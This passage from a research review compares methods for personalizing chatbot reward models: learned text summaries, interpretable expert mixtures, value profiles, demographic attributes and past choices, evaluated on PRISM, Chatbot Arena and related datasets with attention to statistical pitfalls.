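|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 49.5% | 59.8% | 62.9% |
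| Distributional preference learning | 49.0% | 61.8% | 65.3% |
| Variational preference learning | 44.8% | 60.4% | 59.1% |
| Past comparisons in the prompt | 72.5% | 60.1% | 60.6% |
| Summaries without training | 85.8% | 61.3% | 62.3% |
| PLUS | 93.7% | 62.9% | 59.7% |

PLUS was the most accurate method for people whose other conversations were in the training data. For the 308 new users, it was less accurate than both methods that ignore the user and than its own untrained summarizer. The joint training seems to have fitted the summaries too closely to the users in the training data. Nam and colleagues attribute this to PRISM's small size relative to the variety of its participants. They give no margins of error for the PRISM figures, so the ranking of methods a point or two apart is unreliable.

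The summaries of new users still contained some useful information. When Nam and colleagues put them in the prompt of GPT-4o, a general-purpose judge, its accuracy rose from 65.9% to 72.1%. GPT-4.1, a stronger judge, scored 74.4% with or without them. The answers GPT-4o wrote with a summary in its prompt also beat its default answers 72% of the time. A reward model, rather than a person, judged these comparisons. It was given participants' ratings of what they value in an assistant, and a model of this kind predicted only 62.3% of new users' choices.

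### Experts with readable labels

A developer can also make the reward model itself easier to read. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, work with a mixture-of-experts reward model, which contains K small scoring functions called experts. A router looks at the prompt and decides how much each expert counts:

r(x, y) = Σₖ πₖ(x) × rₖ(x, y)

The weights πₖ(x) sum to 1. Under ordinary training, the router gave every expert nearly the same weight, and the experts behaved much alike. Wang and colleagues added three penalties to the loss. The first pushes the router to use few experts for each prompt, the second keeps all the experts in use across many prompts, and the third penalizes correlated reward gaps between experts.

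To label an expert, they gave a language model the 20 prompts on which the router relied on it most and asked what the prompts had in common. One label was "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem". Experts in this sparse version were on average 15 points more accurate than the other experts on the prompts the router sent them. But the labels fit only loosely. The correlation between how well a prompt fit an expert's label and the expert's weight averaged 0.38, which was higher than for any rival method but accounts for about 14% of the variation.

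The sparse version was slightly less accurate than the ordinary mixture. It scored 70.2% against 72.9% on a set of Reddit answers, and 83.8% against 84.8% on preference-700K, a large collection of comparisons. A reward model with a single scoring function scored 70.7% and 83.5%, about the same as the sparse version, so making the mixture legible removed roughly all the accuracy it had gained over a single function.

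Adapting to new preferences became easier. Wang and colleagues froze the experts and retrained only the router on 50 comparisons that followed a criterion such as humour or scientific rigour. Accuracy rose by 25.8 points to 72.1%, compared with a 9.6-point rise to 53.5% for the ordinary mixture. These criteria were far more consistent than a person's taste. On PersonalLLM, a benchmark of simulated users, accuracy rose by only 2.5 points, while the ordinary mixture's fell by 0.7.

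The labels give a user only limited information because they describe kinds of prompt. A user's adapted router could show that the system now relies more on its mathematics expert, but it could not show what the user likes about an answer.

### What a user can correct

A user who disagrees with the description "prefers short answers" can delete it, but can't make the same kind of correction to one of the 512 numbers in a vector. Nam and colleagues present readable summaries as a way to give users more control, and suggest letting people edit them. Ryan and colleagues call their personas far more interpretable than vectors. But editing a profile gives users control only if the reward model's scores depend on what the profile means.

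Users also have to recognize the mistakes, which is hard when the statements are fluent and general. PRISM participants had written a sentence or two about what they most wanted from a language model, and SynthesizeMe did not use these statements. Ryan and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether each persona strongly matched such a statement. With the largest model (70 billion parameters), 56.1% of personas matched their own user's statement, but 46–47% matched a randomly chosen user's. Most of the apparent success therefore came from personas that would suit many people. The most common themes in the Chatbot Arena personas were analytical depth, structured information, curiosity and accuracy, while humour was among the rarest.

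Some of the PLUS summaries have the same weakness. One describes a user as leaning towards "a balanced response between detail and brevity". In the running example, users of both types A and B might accept this description, and it would not help a reward model choose between a brief answer and a detailed one.

A profile can also be accurate and still have little influence. Ryan and colleagues tested the parts of SynthesizeMe separately, with the 70-billion-parameter model as a general-purpose judge:

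| Added to the judge's prompt | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Persona | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Past examples | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Persona and past examples | 62.0% | 57.0% |

The margins of error are about 4 points for Chatbot Arena and 1.2 for PRISM. All of the improvement here comes from the examples, so a user who corrected this persona would not change the examples that shaped the judge's predictions. Personas helped a smaller, 8-billion-parameter model more when it used the larger model's instructions for writing them. A persona alone raised its accuracy on Chatbot Arena from 53.7% to 59.2%. In trained reward models, adding personas changed accuracy by between −1.2 and +0.7 points, well within the margins of error.

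PLUS ties the scores more closely to the summary, since the reward model gets no other information about the user. But the words in the summary may not keep their ordinary meaning, because the loss rewards summaries that help this particular reward model, and the two models adapt to each other. In principle, "enjoys clear explanations" could come to mean a preference for long answers, and a user who edited the phrase would get an unexpected result. A penalty for drifting from the original summarizer works against this, but Nam and colleagues found that a very small penalty worked best on PRISM and the pets data. The improvement in GPT-4o's predictions is reassuring, because GPT-4o had no part in the training and could use only the ordinary meaning of the words.

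An editing test would settle the matter. It would change one sentence of a description and measure whether the scores move in the direction that sentence describes while unrelated scores stay the same. Wang and colleagues ran a comparable test on their experts. They first trained the model on prompts that named a quality to judge by, such as clarity or creativity, and noted which expert handled each quality. They then removed the instruction and raised that expert's weight instead. At full weight, this corrected more than 60% of the choices that the model had got wrong without the expert, and it made few of the correct choices wrong. Raising the weight of a randomly chosen expert also changed many choices but corrected fewer.

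A user who approves every word of their summary may still not foresee how broadly a system will apply those words. Nam and colleagues describe a GPT-4 answer about cutting welfare benefits that cited the importance the user placed on "safety and constructive advice", a phrase from the user's summary. In PRISM, safety is one of the assistant qualities that participants rate, so the user may not have expressed any view about welfare. This example comes from a language model with a profile in its prompt, and a trained reward model might not apply "safety" as broadly.

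The simplest way to give people control over their profile is to let them write it. Nam and colleagues trained a reward model on PRISM participants' own ratings of how much they valued qualities such as creativity and factuality. It predicted 62.6% of known users' choices and 62.3% of new users' choices, compared with 62.9% and 59.7% for PLUS. Inferring the profile therefore gave little or no gain in accuracy over asking users for it, but it saves them effort and can detect preferences they would not think to mention.

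Readable profiles also create a privacy risk because anyone with access to the system can read them. Wang and colleagues warn that more interpretable preference patterns make leaks and misuse of sensitive information more likely. Nam and colleagues recommend removing sensitive details before training.

### Filling gaps with generalizations

A model that writes a persona from a handful of choices has to extrapolate using associations from its general training. If a user's conversations mention grandchildren and church, the model may describe an older, traditional person and add tastes it associates with such people. The model can therefore reintroduce demographic categories that no one entered, even though the developer may have chosen to infer preferences from comparisons to avoid them.

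In the running example, half of older raters are type A, so an older user who has picked one brief answer has an 82% probability of picking a brief answer next time. If the summarizer records "an older person" and omits the choice, the system loses its evidence about the individual, and the prediction falls back to 50%, the average for the age group.

Neither Ryan and colleagues nor Nam and colleagues measured how often this happens. The persona check cannot detect it, because a profile based on a generalization about a group will match the users who fit it. A direct test would give the summarizer conversations that contain identical choices and differ only in cues to the user's age, religion or nationality, then compare the profiles it writes.

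## How well stated attributes predict individual judgements

Researchers can measure how much a piece of information reveals about a person by training two models to predict people's judgements. One model receives only the text being judged. The other also receives the information, such as each person's age or past ratings. The more the second model improves on the first, the more of the hidden context the information supplies. This test puts stated attributes, past choices and text profiles on the same scale. Most researchers who have run it used ratings of single texts, such as how toxic a comment is, and few used choices between chatbot answers.

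### Usable information

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, call the improvement usable information. For a text X, a judgement Y and some information R about the rater, it is

usable information = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, R)

Here H is the lowest average loss any model of a given kind can reach, and the loss on a judgement is the negative natural log of the probability the model gave it, measured in nats. In practice, Sorensen and colleagues fine-tune the same language model twice, with and without the information, and subtract the loss with it from the loss without it on judgements neither version has seen. A gain of 0.1 nats means that the model typically gives a person's actual judgement about 11% more probability.

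In the running example, knowing a rater's age lowers the average loss by 0.013 nats, from 0.680 to 0.667. Knowing one earlier choice the rater made between a brief and a detailed answer lowers it by about 0.21 nats, 16 times as much, and knowing the rater's type lowers it by 0.355 nats.

Stated attributes may be relevant even when they predict judgements poorly, because the model may fail to use them effectively. Accurate predictions may reflect a rater's predictable mistakes as well as their preferences.

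### Attributes, past ratings and text profiles

Sorensen and colleagues compared sources of information on six datasets:

- **OpinionQA** contains answers from about 10,000 Americans to 77 survey questions, many of them political.
- **The toxicity ratings** come from the collection behind Jury Learning.
- **DICES** contains 160 people's ratings of how harmful conversations with a chatbot are.
- **ValuePrism** contains moral judgements, but each of its "raters" is a value, right or duty rather than a person.
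- **Habermas** contains the political opinions of 259 people in the United Kingdom.
- **PRISM** contains choices between chatbot answers.

The researchers randomly split each rater's judgements into two parts. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, read the first part and listed values that the rater might hold, to produce a text profile. A smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, then learned to predict the second part from the profile, the past ratings themselves, the stated attributes or the text alone. The researchers trained it on half of the raters and tested it on the other half, so it could not rely on recognizing individual raters. They repeated this with five random divisions of the raters.

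The table gives the usable information, in nats, for the three large datasets about people.

| Information about the rater | OpinionQA | Toxicity ratings | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single attribute | 0.091 (ideology) | 0.010 (importance of religion) | 0.002 (country) |
| All attributes | 0.128 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| One past rating | 0.023 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| Up to 8 past ratings | 0.117 | 0.069 | 0.089 |
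| Up to 32 past ratings (16 for DICES) | 0.158 | 0.079 | 0.105 |
| Text profile | 0.117 | 0.060 | 0.074 |
| All attributes and text profile | 0.158 | 0.059 | 0.070 |

Past ratings supplied the most information on all three datasets. On the toxicity ratings, a single past rating supplied about five times as much information as all 18 attributes together. The text profiles kept 94% of the information in past ratings on ValuePrism and between 71% and 76% elsewhere. Profile quality depended on the model that wrote the profile. On DICES, profiles by two smaller models made predictions slightly worse than having no information.

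Stated attributes mattered only on OpinionQA, where all 11 together were more informative than eight past answers but less informative than 16. Political ideology alone supplied 0.091 nats and party 0.069, while sex, income and education supplied 0.002 each. Sorensen and colleagues grouped the attributes into what they label identity and value columns. The identity columns together supplied 0.015 nats, and the value columns 0.106. Ideology is itself a political opinion, so it is not surprising that it predicts other political opinions. The OpinionQA result is therefore stronger evidence for the predictive value of attitudes than for that of demographic facts.

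Fleisig and colleagues found gains in the same toxicity collection when they combined demographic facts with survey answers. Sorensen and colleagues gave their model a similar list of attributes but tested it on new raters, and found almost no benefit. The two teams used different models and measures, but the contrast supports the suspicion that a detailed profile had helped Fleisig and colleagues' model recognize individual raters.

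Sorensen and colleagues report that attributes and profiles together generally did better than either alone. The gains came from the two opinion surveys. On OpinionQA, adding attributes raised the profile's usable information from 0.117 to 0.158 nats, as much as 32 past answers supplied. On the toxicity ratings and DICES, adding attributes made no clear difference.

Much of people's behaviour remained unexplained whatever information the model received. The most informative source in the table reduced the loss by 16% on OpinionQA, 14% on the toxicity ratings and 16% on DICES. Some of the remaining loss comes from individual raters judging inconsistently, which no information about a person could remove, and some comes from lasting preferences that the model failed to learn.

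The researchers trained only the model that made the predictions, not the one that wrote the profiles, so training could not turn the profiles into a code that only the models understood. To check this, they gave Gemini a question, two profiles and the predictions made from each, and asked it to match them. In one example, one profile stressed the collective good and the other individual liberty. The two predictions were a 94% chance that the person would call refusing a vaccine immoral and a 92% chance that the person would call it moral. Gemini matched such pairs correctly between 80% and 96% of the time, depending on the dataset, but the researchers had chosen the pairs of profiles whose predictions differed most.

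### Types that do and do not match groups

Sorensen and colleagues also sorted raters into types, much as a mixture model does, but with a readable description for each type. They predicted how a person with each of 100 candidate text profiles would rate every text, and searched for the set of two, four or eight profiles that best fitted the training raters. They assigned each new rater to the type that best predicted that rater's past ratings.

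On DICES, two types gave 0.064 nats, compared with 0.002 for grouping raters by country. The descriptions of the two types differed mainly in how much offensive language the rater would tolerate. On the other two datasets, four types beat the best demographic grouping, with 0.109 nats against 0.091 for ideology on OpinionQA, and 0.029 against 0.010 for the importance of religion on the toxicity ratings. The types have an advantage in this comparison, because assigning someone to a type requires some of that person's ratings, while assigning them to a demographic group does not.

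On OpinionQA, one type consisted almost entirely of self-described conservatives and another mostly of liberals, although the method was not given anyone's ideology. On DICES, the four types were spread almost evenly across every demographic group. Types inferred from judgements can therefore match a social group if membership in that group predicts the judgements, but otherwise they group people differently.

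### The ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy is the assumption that a group average describes each member. Orlikowski and colleagues give the example of white raters, who may on average be more likely to label African American English as toxic, though this need not be true of any particular white rater.

Testing for statistical significance doesn't prevent this mistake. In the running example, 66% of younger raters and 50% of older ones choose the brief answer. With 1,000 raters in each group, the difference would be more than seven times its standard error, too large to reasonably attribute to chance. Yet age would still provide only 0.013 nats of information about each rater's choice. Adding raters makes the estimate of the group difference more certain without reducing the variation within each group.

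Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) tested whether knowing a rater's group improves predictions once a model already has that person's own ratings. They used 111,780 ratings by 5,002 people from the toxicity collection. They processed each comment with RoBERTa and trained a separate final layer on each rater's judgements. They then inserted a layer shared by everyone in a group, such as all raters aged 25 to 34. They did this for gender, age, education and sexual orientation, one at a time.

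An extra layer might help merely by making the network larger, so the researchers trained a third version in which they shuffled the raters among the groups but kept the groups the same size. The table gives some scores as macro F1, which measures how well a model identifies toxic and non-toxic comments, with equal weight for each kind. A perfect score is 100.

| Raters | No group layer | Real groups | Shuffled groups |
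|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | 66.7 | 66.6 | 66.9 |

Real groups did no better than shuffled ones, and the difference was not statistically significant for any attribute. Group membership therefore added nothing detectable to an individual's record. We cannot infer from this how well group membership predicts the judgements of someone with no record, and Orlikowski and colleagues accept that it can serve as a starting estimate. They also suggest that single attributes may be too coarse, since being a man can mean different things depending on education.

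### Profiles that identify a rater

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested attributes in combination. They assembled 147,297 ratings by 2,614 Americans, who had judged texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with the kind of output layer that reward models use. The model received the text alone, the text with the rater's attributes (age, gender, race and education), the text with an ID number for the rater, or the text with both.

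The researchers first tested the model on new texts judged by raters it had seen in training. Attributes improved its predictions on all five tasks, but rater IDs improved them much more, and adding attributes to an ID made no substantial difference. They then tested the model on new raters, and the gain from attributes almost disappeared. If the model had learned how age or education affects people's judgements, the gain should have carried over to new raters of the same age or education.

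To explain the contrast, the researchers looked at which raters had benefited in the first test. The gains were largest for raters whose combination of attributes was unique in the test data, while those with common combinations saw no consistent or substantial gain. If only one rater is a Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, for example, that description identifies her as well as her name would. The model had mostly used the attributes to identify individuals and then relied on what it had learned from their other ratings.

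The same shortcut could make an attribute-conditioned reward model seem better than it is. If its developer tests it on the raters who supplied the training data, a long list of attributes may improve accuracy because it identifies individual raters. The model would then apply a rater's personal tastes to any new user with the same attributes, even though those tastes may have nothing to do with the attributes.

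The four attributes in the 2025 study did not include politics or religion, which were the most informative attributes on OpinionQA.

### A larger effect from combined attributes

Zhang and Çöltekin reached a more favourable conclusion in 2026. They used the toxicity collection and a separate set of hate speech ratings, with attributes that included education, politics, age, gender, race and sexuality. Their method, Socio-Contrastive Learning, converts each rater's full list of attributes into a learned vector. Training pulls two raters' vectors together if they gave the same text the same label and pushes them apart if they disagreed. A network then predicts each rater's label from this vector and the text.

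The table gives the F1 score for hateful or toxic comments, where 1 is perfect. The text-only model learned from each comment's majority label. The model with separate outputs had one output per rater, as in the 2023 study by Orlikowski and colleagues.

| Model | Hate speech | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.415 | 0.486 |
| Separate output for each rater | 0.608 | 0.543 |
| Simple list of attributes | 0.687 | 0.616 |
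| Socio-Contrastive Learning | 0.725 | 0.645 |

Zhang and Çöltekin conclude that richer combinations of attributes contribute substantially to predicting individual judgements. They attribute the null result of the 2023 experiment partly to its design, since an output layer that learns from only about 20 ratings is unlikely to find a pattern. That criticism is fair, but it does not apply to the 2025 study or to Value Profiles, which used no such layers and still found little benefit for new raters outside political opinion.

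Differences in the type of text can't explain the disagreement with the 2023 study either, because both studies used the toxicity collection. Much of the apparent effect seems to come from a weak baseline. About 43% of the individual hate speech labels in the test data were "hateful", so labelling every comment hateful would score 0.60, well above the text-only model's 0.415. Labelling every comment toxic would score 0.62 on the toxicity collection, about the same as the model given a simple list of attributes.

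The text-only model did far better when Zhang and Çöltekin changed the network that converts comments into numbers. With BERT, it scored 0.698 on hate speech, compared with 0.708 for Socio-Contrastive Learning, and with RoBERTa the scores were 0.702 and 0.710. These differences are smaller than the variation between training runs. On toxicity, Socio-Contrastive Learning kept an advantage of between 0.03 and 0.04. This may not come from the attributes alone, because the text-only model was trained on majority labels and Socio-Contrastive Learning on individual ones.

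How the researchers split the data could explain some of the remaining gain. They separated the texts but not the raters, and their counts imply that all but one of the 2,263 raters in the hate speech test had also supplied training data. In the toxicity test, about two-thirds had. A vector that summarizes many attributes could therefore identify a rater from the training data, as in the 2025 study. Testing the method on new raters would show how much of the gain persists without this overlap.

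Zhang and Çöltekin also examined which attributes shaped the learned vectors. On hate speech, a rater's nearest neighbours had the same level of education 63% of the time, compared with 24% by chance. But each vector starts from the rater's list of attributes, so raters who share an attribute begin closer together, and the clustering does not by itself show that education predicts judgements.

### New people and new texts

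A model's accuracy can depend heavily on whether it is tested on new raters or new texts. *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization* (Plepi, Neuendorf and colleagues, 2022) studied 210,000 verdicts by 13,000 Reddit users on who was in the wrong in a personal conflict. One of its models represented each user by an average of that user's other comments. It predicted 86% of verdicts by new users on conflicts from the training data, but only 66.5% of verdicts by users from the training data on new conflicts, where always giving the most common verdict would have been right 71% of the time.

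The high score for new users depended little on information about them. A model given only a user's ID number scored 84%, even though the ID of a user who wasn't in the training data carries no information. The model was trained on other people's verdicts on the same conflict, so it could predict that the new user would agree with them.

In the 2025 test on new raters, the texts could be familiar from training, and in OpinionQA and DICES every rater judged the same items, so none of these tests combined a new person with entirely new texts. A chatbot can't rely on familiar texts, because a new user usually brings new prompts too.

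### Averages over many raters

Attributes can be more useful for predicting the average of many judgements than for predicting one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, show why by dividing each judgement into three parts: how people in general see the text, how people with the rater's attributes differ from that, and whatever is peculiar to the individual. If the peculiarities are independent of each other and have variance σ², the expected squared error for the average of n raters is

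error = model's own error + σ²/n

Suppose σ² is 0.20 and attributes reduce the model's own error from 0.03 to 0.02. For one rater, the total falls from 0.23 to 0.22, or about 4%. For an average of 50 raters, with the same reduction, the total falls from 0.034 to 0.024, or 29%. The percentage is larger because averaging cuts individual variation from 0.20 to 0.004, although the attributes are equally informative in both cases.

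Wang and colleagues found this pattern in three sets of offensiveness ratings. Adding attributes to trained models slightly lowered their accuracy in predicting individual judgements, from 58.3% to 58.0%, when offensive and inoffensive judgements counted equally. But it reduced the squared error in predicting a text's average rating from 0.120 to 0.095, and to 0.075 when the model also reasoned about how the rater's background might matter.

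Some of the improvement in averages could occur even if the model has learned nothing about how groups differ. A model that sees only the text has no basis for predicting different answers for different raters, so its average tends towards a flat yes or no. Adding attributes makes its predictions vary, which can bring their average closer to that of a divided public even if the model assigns the answers to the wrong people. Shuffling the attributes among raters, as in the 2023 study, would show how much of the improvement depends on matching attributes to the right raters.

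The individual results are consistent with the small share of variation that attributes explain. No single attribute accounted for more than 6.2% of the variation among people who rated the same text, and on DICES none exceeded 1.7%. In the running example, age explains about 2.6% of the variation in choices, which is within this range. Unlike a jury, a personalized reward model cannot average out the remaining variation.

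### When attributes help

Stated attributes improve predictions most clearly when a question concerns the attribute itself, as with ideology and political opinions. Orlikowski and colleagues cite evidence that people often judge content more toxic if it attacks their own group, as LGBTQ raters do with homophobic comments. Wang and colleagues' model correctly predicted that a Japanese rater would object to a post that most people found inoffensive but that touched on a historically sensitive subject for Japanese readers. Broad datasets may contain few such cases because their creators usually assign texts to raters at random. An average over a whole dataset can therefore hide a real benefit on a few subjects.

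Combining attributes helps if several of them are relevant. On OpinionQA, the full list supplied 0.128 nats, while ideology alone supplied 0.091. On the toxicity ratings, all 18 attributes together supplied less than the best single attribute, although the difference is close to the margin of error.

Attributes are most useful at cold start, and even a short record of the user's judgements can be a better predictor. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) compared how well different kinds of facts that Reddit users had revealed about themselves predicted their verdicts. Demographic facts worked better than any other kind of disclosure but worse than five of the user's own comments on similar matters. Using many or all of a user's posts worked less well than using a few similar ones.

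This is a problem for developers because attributes helped least in tests on new raters, except on political opinions. Asking about the user's attitude to the subject would probably help more than a standard demographic form.

These findings may not transfer directly to choices between chatbot answers. On DICES, the two types of rater differed mainly in how strict they were. A few past ratings can show how strict a rater is, which helps predict every later rating. But when a strict rater compares two answers, the strictness lowers both rewards by about the same amount and cancels out of the Bradley–Terry probability. Ratings of single texts may therefore overstate how well a person's attributes or past judgements predict which of two answers they will choose.

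PRISM is the only one of the six datasets in Value Profiles that contains such choices. Sorensen and colleagues warn that its results are noisy because it supplied only about 8,000 judgements. All the attributes together supplied 0.005 nats, up to eight past choices supplied 0.009, and a text profile supplied 0.020. The losses used to calculate these figures have margins of error between 0.004 and 0.008. The profile's lead is suspect because a profile contains no evidence about the rater beyond the choices it summarizes. Either chance inflated its score or the model failed to make full use of the choices themselves.

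## Tests on real chat preferences

PRISM and Chatbot Arena, two public datasets of real preferences, link each choice between chatbot answers to the person who made it. However, each has only a few comparisons per person.

### The two collections

PRISM's 1,500 participants began with a survey about their demographics, personal values and use of language models (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *PRISM-X*). They also wrote a few sentences about how they wanted an AI system to behave. Each participant then held up to six conversations, some on any topic and others on their values or a controversial subject. Participants wrote an opening prompt, rated up to four models' answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and continued with the model they had rated highest. They rated two more answers at each later turn. Researchers turn these ratings into comparisons by pairing answers from the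 same turn, so four rated answers give six comparisons.

The public Chatbot Arena data contains 33,000 votes by 13,383 people, or about 2.5 each. It records no voter attributes, so researchers can use it to test methods that learn from past choices but not methods that need demographics. Many visitors were also trying to make the models fail rather than asking questions they cared about.

People in both collections wrote their own prompts, so two people almost never judged the same pair of answers. The data therefore doesn't directly show how often people disagree.

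### Selecting contested comparisons

Ryan and colleagues built a benchmark called PersonalRewardBench by searching both collections for comparisons on which people might reasonably disagree. They used three filters:

1. They kept only people with at least five comparisons.
2. GPT-4o-mini removed prompts and answers that left no room for taste, such as a request to sort some numbers. It agreed with the researchers' own labels 83% of the time.
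3. Five language models judged each remaining pair in both orders, and the researchers removed the pairs on which all five agreed. In those cases one answer was probably much better, or the person had chosen a bad answer by mistake.

They also dropped PRISM pairs with ratings less than 10 points apart on the 100-point scale.

| Comparisons left after | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| First filter | 10,092 (1,004 people) | 52,580 (1,294 people) |
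| Second filter | 3,927 (353 people) | 26,663 (734 people) |
| Third filter | 1,338 (131 people) | 16,705 (720 people) |

The third filter selects pairs on which language models disagree, but people may disagree on different ones. It also makes the benchmark hard for language-model judges by design, and it removes every choice in which a person disagreed with all five models. Some of those choices were mistakes, but others may have been the clearest evidence of unusual preferences.

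Half of the people were test users. Each method was given the earliest 70% of a test user's comparisons and had to predict the rest. The typical PRISM user had 22 comparisons in total, from only five conversations.

### Results on PRISM

The table shows the share of PRISM choices that each method predicted correctly with Llama 3.1 8B. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | Information about the user | Trained on comparisons | Accuracy |
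|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | None | No | 52.80% ± 1.24 |
| Judge | Demographics | No | 54.06% ± 1.24 |
| PAL | Past comparisons | Yes | 54.23% ± 1.73 |
| Group Preference Optimization | Past comparisons | Yes | 56.48% ± 1.24 |
| Variational preference learning | Past comparisons | Yes | 58.23% ± 1.75 |
| Pooled reward model | None | Yes, on more data | 64.29% ± 1.73 |

Group Preference Optimization converts each of a person's past comparisons into a list of numbers, and a small transformer network uses these lists to predict the person's next choices. The network is trained to do this for many people, so it can adapt to a new user without further training. The method was designed to predict how groups answer surveys, and Ryan and colleagues adapted it to individuals.

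The pooled reward model was the most accurate method, even though it had no information about the user. It scored 11.5 points higher than the judge that also lacked this information, so learning what PRISM participants generally like helped more than any method's information about individuals. The pooled model also outperformed the three personalized reward models on Chatbot Arena, scoring 68.3% while they scored between 54.9% and 56.7%.

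The pooled model had much more training data, so these results don't show that personalization makes a reward model worse. Ryan and colleagues trained it on 43,532 PRISM comparisons from the unfiltered collection, more than two and a half times as many as in the whole filtered set. These included the test users' own earlier choices, although the model had no way to link them to those users.

Another result suggests that the filters left many comparisons on which most participants would agree. *PEBS* (2026) reports that a pooled model with 7 billion parameters correctly predicted 64.00% of the choices of 278 new PRISM participants on comparisons that were not selected for disagreement. That is close to the accuracy on the filtered set, but this evidence is only suggestive because the two tests used different base models and different comparisons.

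### Past choices against demographics

Ryan and colleagues recommend that developers who must choose between collecting demographics and past interactions collect past interactions. Methods that used past comparisons beat the judge that used demographics, by up to 4.17 points with the 8-billion-parameter model.

That figure compares variational preference learning, which was trained on PRISM comparisons and given past choices, with a prompted judge that was given demographics but had no such training. Training helped a great deal even without any information about the user, so it could account for the whole gap. No reward model in the benchmark was trained with demographics as an input.

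The other gaps are smaller. PAL led the demographic judge by 0.17 points, well within the margins of error, and Group Preference Optimization's interval just touched the judge's.

Comparing only prompted judges removes the difference in training, but the result depends on model size. With 70 billion parameters, the best judge given users' past choices scored 57.8%, and the judge given demographics scored 53.9%. With 3 billion parameters, the demographic judge did better, scoring 55.0% against 52.2% for the best version of SynthesizeMe, which describes users from their choices. A small model may be able to use a list of facts but fail to infer a person's tastes from a series of long texts.

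*P-GenRM* tests prompted judges more cleanly by giving the same model either demographics or a selection of the user's past choices. On PRISM, the 8-billion-parameter judge scored 52.0% with no information, 53.0% with demographics and 56.2% with past choices. The larger version scored 54.2% with demographics and 57.1% with past choices. The standard errors were below one point, so both judges clearly did better with past choices than with demographics.

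But demographics are only one kind of stated attribute. In a smaller test on 15% of the PRISM data, the same researchers gave OpenAI's reasoning model o3 different parts of the survey.

| Information given to o3 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 62.42% |
| Self-description | 63.22% |
| Demographics | 63.34% |
| Ratings of qualities such as factuality | 63.63% |
| Description inferred from past choices | 64.02% |
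| Stated wishes for how the AI should behave | 64.24% |
| Inferred description, wishes and ratings | 66.17% |

A few sentences in the user's own words were about as useful as a description inferred from past choices, and combining sources worked best. The table has no margins of error and most differences are below two points, so the ranking of the individual sources is uncertain.

Past choices do not always help either. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) reports that two methods that summarized a person's entire history did worse on PRISM than using no personal information. Ryan and colleagues found that each extra comparison raised their judge's accuracy by about 0.8 points on Chatbot Arena, but found no such trend on PRISM. They suspect that extra comparisons from a PRISM participant often just come from a longer conversation about the same subject.

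A fair test of trained reward models would involve training one design four times on the same preference comparisons: with no information about the rater, with stated attributes, with past choices, and with both. It would also test every version on new users and include the shuffled-user control. The Value Profiles experiment came close, but its PRISM sample was too small to separate the effects of attributes and past choices. A literature search found no study that ran this test with reward models, so the claim that past choices predict preferences better than demographics do is well supported only for prompted judges that are large enough.

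### Disagreement among users and the cost of adapting

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods on three datasets to see how much disagreement among users matters. Two datasets used simulated users. In P-SOUPS, the users had opposite tastes in expertise, informativeness and style. In PersonalLLM, the users were eight public reward models. The third dataset, TL;DR, contained five real people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts.

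| Dataset | Comparisons with any disagreement | Comparisons where at least 30% opposed the majority |
|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS (simulated) | 100% | 98% |
| PersonalLLM (simulated) | 87% | 16% |
| TL;DR (real people) | 49% | 27% |

The gap between methods reached 36% where users strongly disagreed. On the summaries chosen by real people, all but one of the methods scored about the same. The exception, which put similar past choices in a small model's prompt, did little better than guessing. Each of the five people agreed with the majority between 81% and 87% of the time, so a pooled model already predicted their choices well.

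Training a separate reward model for each user consistently worked well. Combining a shared model with a learned vector for each user improved on this by up to 6%, because this method could also learn from other users. But the separate models better captured the preferences of a PersonalLLM user who agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The combined method captured that user's preferences only partly, and the pooled model failed to capture them.

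The ranking of methods also depended on the dataset. On PersonalLLM, Group Preference Optimization needed only 30 to 300 comparisons from a new user to approach the accuracy of a reward model trained on all of that user's data. On P-SOUPS, the same method failed to learn the users' opposing preferences, and more training data did not help.

Dong and colleagues also tested whether adapting a reward model to one person damages its general judgement, an effect they call the "personalization tax". They took a reward model that already performed well on safety and reasoning, trained it further on a single user's choices, and tested it on RewardBench, a general benchmark of whether reward models prefer correct and safe answers. Performance on safety and reasoning fell by as much as 20% after training on simulated users, but remained largely stable after training on the real people's choices between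 summaries.

This is direct evidence about trained reward models, but the cause of the loss is less clear. The P-SOUPS users differ in things like style, and training on their choices does little to maintain the model's preference for safe answers. Any further training on such narrow data might cause the same forgetting, even if the data came from many people. Training a pooled model on an equal amount of the same data would show how much of the loss comes from adapting to an individual.

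### Progress in 2026

*P-GenRM* reports higher accuracy on PersonalRewardBench than earlier methods. Its reward model reads some of the user's past choices and any stated wishes, then describes what the user probably wants in the current situation. It turns this description into weighted criteria and scores each answer against them. The researchers first trained the model on successful examples of this process. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct predictions and criteria that covered the user's wishes, and finally trained it on harder comparisons.

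The 8-billion-parameter model correctly predicted 65.3% of PRISM choices, compared with 63.3% for a pooled reward model. The paper reports an average improvement of 2.31% over the best earlier method, and the four differences in its results table average about 2.2 percentage points. Accuracy on PRISM rose to 68.1% when the system scored each answer 16 times for the user and added scores inferred from the preferences of eight similar users.

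The model relies on the user's own information. When it used only the preferences of the eight similar users, its accuracy fell to 57.7%, below the pooled model's. But the researchers did not train a version without any user information. Some of the model's two-point lead over the pooled model may therefore come from writing out its reasoning before scoring, which could help even if the reasoning were the same for every user.

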